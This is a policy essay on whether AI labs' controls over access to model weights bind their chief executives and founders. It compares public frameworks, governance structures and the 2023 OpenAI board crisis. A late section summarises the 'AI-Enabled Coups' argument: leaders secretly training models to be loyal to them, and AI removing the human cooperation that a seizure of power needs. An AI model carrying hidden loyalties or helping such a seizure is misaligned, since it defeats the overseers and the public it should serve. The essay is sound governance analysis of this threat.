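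Both are better evidence than a framework, because someone outside the company has examined records of what it does. An auditor might sample access requests to check that each has the approval the company's rules require, or check that people who left the company lost their access promptly. This can reveal careless administration, which gives insiders many of their opportunities.

A company largely decides which systems a security audit covers and which controls it describes. A certificate for a customer product may not extend to the clusters where researchers train unreleased models. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if only one requires a second approval for access to model weights. Customers can usually read a SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public often knows little more than that the report exists.

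These audits are weakest on insiders with approved access. Suppose a researcher asks for the weights on Monday, a colleague approves, and her permission expires on Friday. An auditor who samples her request will find that every control worked, even if she copied the model on Thursday. To catch her, the auditor would have to examine what she did with the access, which an ordinary check of approvals doesn't cover.

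Penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its systems, are more relevant to insider access. Testers who get in have proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that one team could not get in from one starting point in the time it had. Testers who start on the open internet may spend the whole exercise trying to get the access that an insider has on her first day.

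A company could test this case by giving a tester the account and permissions of an approved researcher, placing a dummy file the size of a real model where the weights would be, and asking the tester to get it out. Most of the security staff would not know about the test beforehand. The company could then publish how much of the file got out and how long staff took to notice, without revealing the route. The test would show whether the limits on outgoing data, the alarms and the people who respond to them can stop someone with fully authorized access, but not whether fear of being caught deters real employees, because the tester would not face punishment.

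## Whether the controls bind founders, chief executives and senior leaders

The tester in that exercise starts with an approved researcher's account. No developer discussed so far has described a test that starts with the chief executive's account. Someone testing that account might not need to evade any alarms, because the people who approve requests for the weights, and the people who could switch off the approval rule, usually work for the chief executive.

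### Three questions to ask of an access rule

Whether a rule binds a leader depends on the answers to three questions:

1. May the leader reach the weights alone?
2. May the leader direct the person who approves the request?
3. May the leader change or suspend the rule?

A rule can do well on the first question but badly on the other two. Suppose software blocks access to the weights until a second employee approves. The chief executive can't get access alone, but can ask a direct report to approve. If that person refuses, the chief executive may be able to have someone more willing added to the list of approvers, or declare an emergency and have the check turned off.

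Most developers write their rules for employees in general. Anthropic, for example, requires a second approval for "any employee" who needs model weights, and that wording covers the chief executive. If software enforces the rule without exceptions, senior leaders can't skip the approval, but they may still outrank the person who gives it.

An explicit mention of executives is better evidence, since someone had to consider their case, but such mentions are rare. The EU Code of Practice lists "senior management" among possible insider threats, and RAND recommends an outside reporting channel for cases that involve a senior official. Among the developers, only Anthropic mentions its chief executive, and does so in a recommendation to the whole industry.

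### Why rank matters

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an insider attempts misuse with probability 0.01, and an independent approver lets the attempt pass with probability 0.05. The probability of successful misuse is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Now suppose the insider is a leader and the approver is a subordinate who gives way with probability 0.9. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, 18 times as high as before. With no approver it would be 0.01, so the second approval removes only a tenth of the risk, although the log would still record that two people agreed.

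Requiring approval from more subordinates barely reduces the risk. With two, the risk would be 0.0081 if each decided independently, but in practice the second would probably follow the first. An approver who reports to someone else would reduce the risk much more, to 0.002 if that person gave in with probability 0.2.

A company has far more engineers than leaders, but at these rates, five leaders with compliant approvers would account for nearly half of the expected successful misuse in a group that also included 100 engineers with independent approvers. The leaders would produce 0.045 expected cases and the engineers 0.05.

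The weakest assumption is that leaders are as likely to attempt misuse as anyone else. A founder whose shares are worth billions has little reason to sell a model to a rival. But a leader would have to be 18 times less likely than an engineer to attempt misuse for the two to pose the same risk, and some kinds of misuse may appeal more to leaders, such as using an unfiltered model against a competitor or training a model to favour their own interests. The 0.9 is also a guess. Employees might well refuse an obviously criminal order, but a routine-sounding request from the boss is much harder to question.

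### What the companies' texts say about leaders

The table compares the public documents of the seven American developers on the three questions. It leaves out the leading Chinese developers because they have not published a procedure for accessing unreleased weights.

| | May a leader reach the weights alone? | May a leader direct the approver? | May a leader change or suspend the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
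| Anthropic | No, if "any employee" includes executives | Not stated | The board must approve policy changes, but the access procedure is not in the policy |
| OpenAI | No under the 2024 post; the 2026 framework gives multi-party approval only as an example | Not stated | Exceptions allowed in 2024; who grants them is not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated; preventing unilateral access is an example for level 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
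| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; two senior leaders oversee access controls on critical models |
| xAI | Not stated; access depends on role | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Access to high-risk models is limited to core research, safety and security teams | No approver mentioned | Not stated; the board and internal auditors oversee the framework |
| Amazon | Not stated; access depends on permission groups | Not stated for weights | Not stated |

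Microsoft's rule may restrict its chief executive more than requiring a second approval would, since a chief executive would not normally belong to any of the listed teams. Amazon's permission groups could have the same effect, because a leader who wanted access would first have to join a group, which is more noticeable than filing a request. Neither company discloses whether a leader could order staff to add them to a team or group.

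Anthropic has disclosed a little more on the second question, and it isn't reassuring. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic listed "employee approval" as one of the steps before access, and in May 2025 it described the step as peer review. A chief executive has no peers among the staff, except perhaps the other founders. The plans also included an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee security. Such a council could help get money and attention for security work, but reporting an executive to it would be awkward.

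On the third question, Anthropic has a written procedure for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic describes two-party control outside that policy, in a separate report and a non-binding list. Judging by the public texts, management could change who approves access without a board vote, as long as Anthropic disclosed any noteworthy change, usually in its next Risk Report.

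A board vote does little to constrain management if the board agrees with it. Williams and Freund recount that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and it made this change openly. Leaders who want a weaker access rule could revise it in the same way.

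Anthropic staff who see a leader break the policy can report it anonymously. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for the chief executive, but staff can choose among recipients, and the board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. Anthropic also expanded its reporting channels in February 2026, in a separate document that may cover reports about the chief executive.

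### The clause about the chief executive

The clearest statement about leaders from any developer has been in Anthropic's policy since version 3.0. Anthropic writes that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models would give little help to anyone planning a catastrophe, even a malicious insider "with maximal levels of access". It expects this to require an internal usage policy, and compartmentalization, controls "and/or" monitoring to stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around that policy.

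The clause covers more than copying weights. Anthropic writes that developers must also account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than those customers get, and for unauthorised changes to models. Two-party control over weights limits these powers least. The clause also names the "most privileged technical employees", who may have more practical ability to do harm than the chief executive.

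The clause also has gaps. Because of the "and/or", a company could rely on monitoring alone, which might reveal a chief executive's misuse only after the harm is done. The controls protect a usage policy but don't settle who writes it. A chief executive who can rewrite the policy has no need to circumvent it, so the clause leaves the third question open.

Anthropic has not promised to follow the clause. A table in the policy has separate columns for thresholds of capability or use, Anthropic's own plan, and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". The clause is in the last column, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those recommendations.

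Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations continuously for models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It also expects to meet them for models that could sabotage the company from inside. For the row that contains the clause, however, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk and can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

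That row covers automated research, and its threshold can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Or AI progress could speed up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one year. That speedup would also have to be plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

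Anthropic's own plan for this threshold has five parts:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- "eyes on everything" logging of AI development
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

The logging is supposed to catch concerning behaviour by human insiders, and a chief executive is one. But the plan does not mention executives, restrict what they can do or specify who would read an alert about them.

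The clause could still become binding through an appendix in which Anthropic makes a few commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must require a strong argument, "along the lines of" the industry-wide recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make a similar argument, it must match their overall precautions. The clause therefore has some force if Anthropic is far ahead or if everyone else is careful, but it remains advice in an ordinary close race.

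### What followed in November 2026

Anthropic reached the threshold during its preparations to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant passage in its securities filings:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past missed an acceleration until afterwards |
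| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The judgement was close even on past data. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. The November decision is harder to check because it depends on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

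Anthropic announced no new restriction on its leaders. It told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. By then Anthropic had already completed one part of its plan, the internal red-teaming goal, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as completed on 6 October.

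This isn't a breach of the policy. Reaching the threshold activates Anthropic's own plan, which does not include the clause about the chief executive. Even the commitments that depend on competitors may not apply yet. They require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and the filing was about expected models and the pace of progress. One day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

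Anthropic had described in advance what the industry should do at this point, which came within nine months of version 3.0 of its policy. Through four revisions, it kept the clause about its chief executive but changed the definition of the threshold, and it acknowledged at least two of those changes. It may make more. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest, reports that the 2 November filing warned of a possible rewrite of the policy. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it meets the recommendations for any threshold it has crossed, and that discussion should cover the clause about its chief executive.

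### Who stands above the leaders

A body meant to hold a leader to an access rule needs the power to act and a way to find out that the leader broke the rule. Public documents describe such bodies' powers in great detail, especially for Anthropic, but hardly describe how they would find out about a violation.

The trustees of **Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust** have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by the company's outside lawyers, explains that the trust was designed to eventually elect a majority of the board. It now elects four of the seven directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which a single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share.

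This arrangement makes it hard for any one founder to take control. If most of the co-founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The directors chosen by the trust could in principle outvote the founders and dismiss the chief executive.

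The trust's directors lacked a majority in early October 2026 because one of its four board seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see how anyone could override or dissolve the trust.

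The founders are also close to the process for choosing their overseers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Existing trustees choose new ones, but must first notify the board's nominating committee, on which Amodei also sits. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that Anthropic could appoint an insider to that committee because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from some stock-exchange rules. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent, with two members who don't work for Anthropic: Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

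*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee couldn't veto a chief executive's request for the weights. Under the safety policy, Anthropic regularly briefs the trust on training, tests and safeguards, and needs its approval to choose outside reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and then inform the board and the trust. Both bodies must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

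**OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee** has more direct power over models because it can delay or stop a release. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The power to block releases does little to constrain a leader who uses a model before release, but the committee also oversees security practices and could ask about leaders' access.

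**Alphabet**, Google's parent company, has more layers of management. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to the board. Google's central security staff are outside the laboratory, so an approver on that staff might be fairly independent of the laboratory's leaders. The same could be true at Microsoft and Amazon. Controls are harder to apply to Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half of the shareholder votes through shares with ten votes each. Brin has also worked on Gemini, so an engineer who received a request from him would be dealing with a colleague who can help replace the board.

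Meta and xAI have the most concentrated control. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of its votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their boards can advise them and have legal duties to other shareholders, but could hardly remove either man against his will. Neither company's framework describes a person or body that could refuse its founder access to a model. xAI has blamed two changes to Grok's instructions on unauthorised edits, and the public can't tell whether an edit Musk ordered would need anyone else's approval.

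None of these companies has said that its board, trust or committee receives records of who opened the weights. The closest arrangement is Anthropic's quarterly board update on reports of noncompliance, which depends on an employee noticing something and deciding to report it.

Access records matter more for leaders than for engineers because a security team can report an engineer to management, but to report the chief executive it has to bypass the person who sets its budget. A company could largely avoid this problem by having software send every record of a senior leader's access, and every suspension of the rules, directly to a board committee. The list should be short, and the committee would not need to understand the research to ask why a chief executive had accessed the model weights at all.

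### What OpenAI's board crisis showed

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its directors controlled the business and owed nothing to its investors. They fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave in after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

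The dispute is only indirect evidence because it wasn't about access to weights, but it shows that staff loyalty can defeat a formal power. An approver who refused a popular chief executive might be opposed by nearly all of their colleagues, even if the rules supported the refusal. That makes the 0.9 in the arithmetic look less extreme. However, signing a letter to save a colleague's job, and perhaps the value of one's own shares, is very different from helping that colleague misuse a model.

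Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman responded that a review by an outside law firm had found that Altman's dismissal was not about product safety or security. Whoever is right about Altman, the old board depended on him for much of what it knew. A board with its own access records would at least have evidence to show the staff when it acted.

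Anthropic's structure might not fare better in a similar fight. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. A similar alliance at OpenAI won by threatening to quit, and at Anthropic it would also have votes. Employees may be the first to notice if a trust goes wrong, which is a decent reason to give them a say, but doing so makes the trust weakest against a leader they admire.

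### The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*

If a chief executive's worst option were to sell a copy of a model, boards could perhaps treat leaders' access as an ordinary problem of corporate fraud. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that the stakes may become much higher. Someone who seizes a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that check in three ways:

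1. Leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. The leader of an AI project could secretly train its models to serve that leader, and the models might keep this loyalty after governments and armies adopt them.
3. A few senior people could have exclusive use of superhuman skill in areas such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

None of these requires anyone to steal a model, because the leader of an AI project already has it. Limits on outgoing data, which are among the best defences against theft, would therefore be almost irrelevant. Controls on training and internal use would matter much more, but these are the areas where developers have disclosed the least about their own staff.

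Davidson and colleagues propose that developers adopt rules against using AI to seize power and enforce them, including on internal use. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to have security strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with a model or its safeguards. They also recommend sharing the most advanced capabilities among several parties, so that no small group has sole use of them, and giving governments more oversight of the leading projects.

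In terms of the three questions, a leader would need someone else's agreement to train a model or remove its safeguards, would have no control over that person, and could not lift the requirement alone. If the reviewer were an AI, the leader would also have to be unable to edit its instructions. An AI has no career to protect, but whoever can edit its instructions can direct it more reliably than any subordinate.

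The argument depends on AI being able to do the work of many skilled people. Nobody has staged such a coup, and a leader's advantage would shrink if several companies had equally strong models. But Anthropic's threshold is a reasonable sign of when to take the scenario seriously, because it describes AI that can replace a whole research staff or greatly speed up its work. A company at that point may also employ fewer people who could notice a secret training run and object.

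### Three objections

The need to act quickly in an emergency justifies letting a leader halt things alone, but it does much less to justify letting a leader open or copy a model alone. If a model is breaking into other companies' systems, a leader needs to be able to stop it, cut off an account or close a network without waiting for a committee. One person can hold this power safely enough, because a mistaken shutdown costs money and someone can reverse it, while a copied model can't be recovered. There may be rare emergencies in which staff must move weights quickly, for instance out of a data centre under attack, but two people on call could approve that in minutes.

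Directors and officers already have a legal duty to act in the company's interests. A chief executive who took the company's most valuable asset for personal use would break that duty even if the access rules allowed it. Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But courts enforce these duties only after a breach, and only if someone discovers it and sues. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so most of the people a misused model might hurt could not.

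The new AI laws may also fail to bind leaders because of how they are worded. California's SB 53 covers "unauthorized" modification or transfer of weights. If a chief executive has the power to authorise copies, the company could argue that the chief executive's own copy was authorised. Prosecutors could show that Linwei Ding had broken Google's rules when he uploaded its files. They would have a harder case against a leader whose company had never written a rule for leaders, so access rules and legal duties work better together.

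Some companies probably limit their senior leaders' access without saying so publicly. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have no daily need for model weights, and a large company that assigns permissions by job would have little reason to give them access. Such limits may be less likely at a smaller laboratory whose founders still do research.

The usual security reason for silence is weak when the question is whether controls bind a company's leaders. Disclosing which engineers can copy a model gives attackers targets, but disclosing that the chief executive can't open it alone gives criminals and foreign agencies less reason to threaten or hack that person. A company could publish this in a sentence without revealing how the control works. The laws in California and New York don't require this disclosure, so companies have had no particular reason to make it, whether or not their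 leaders are already bound.
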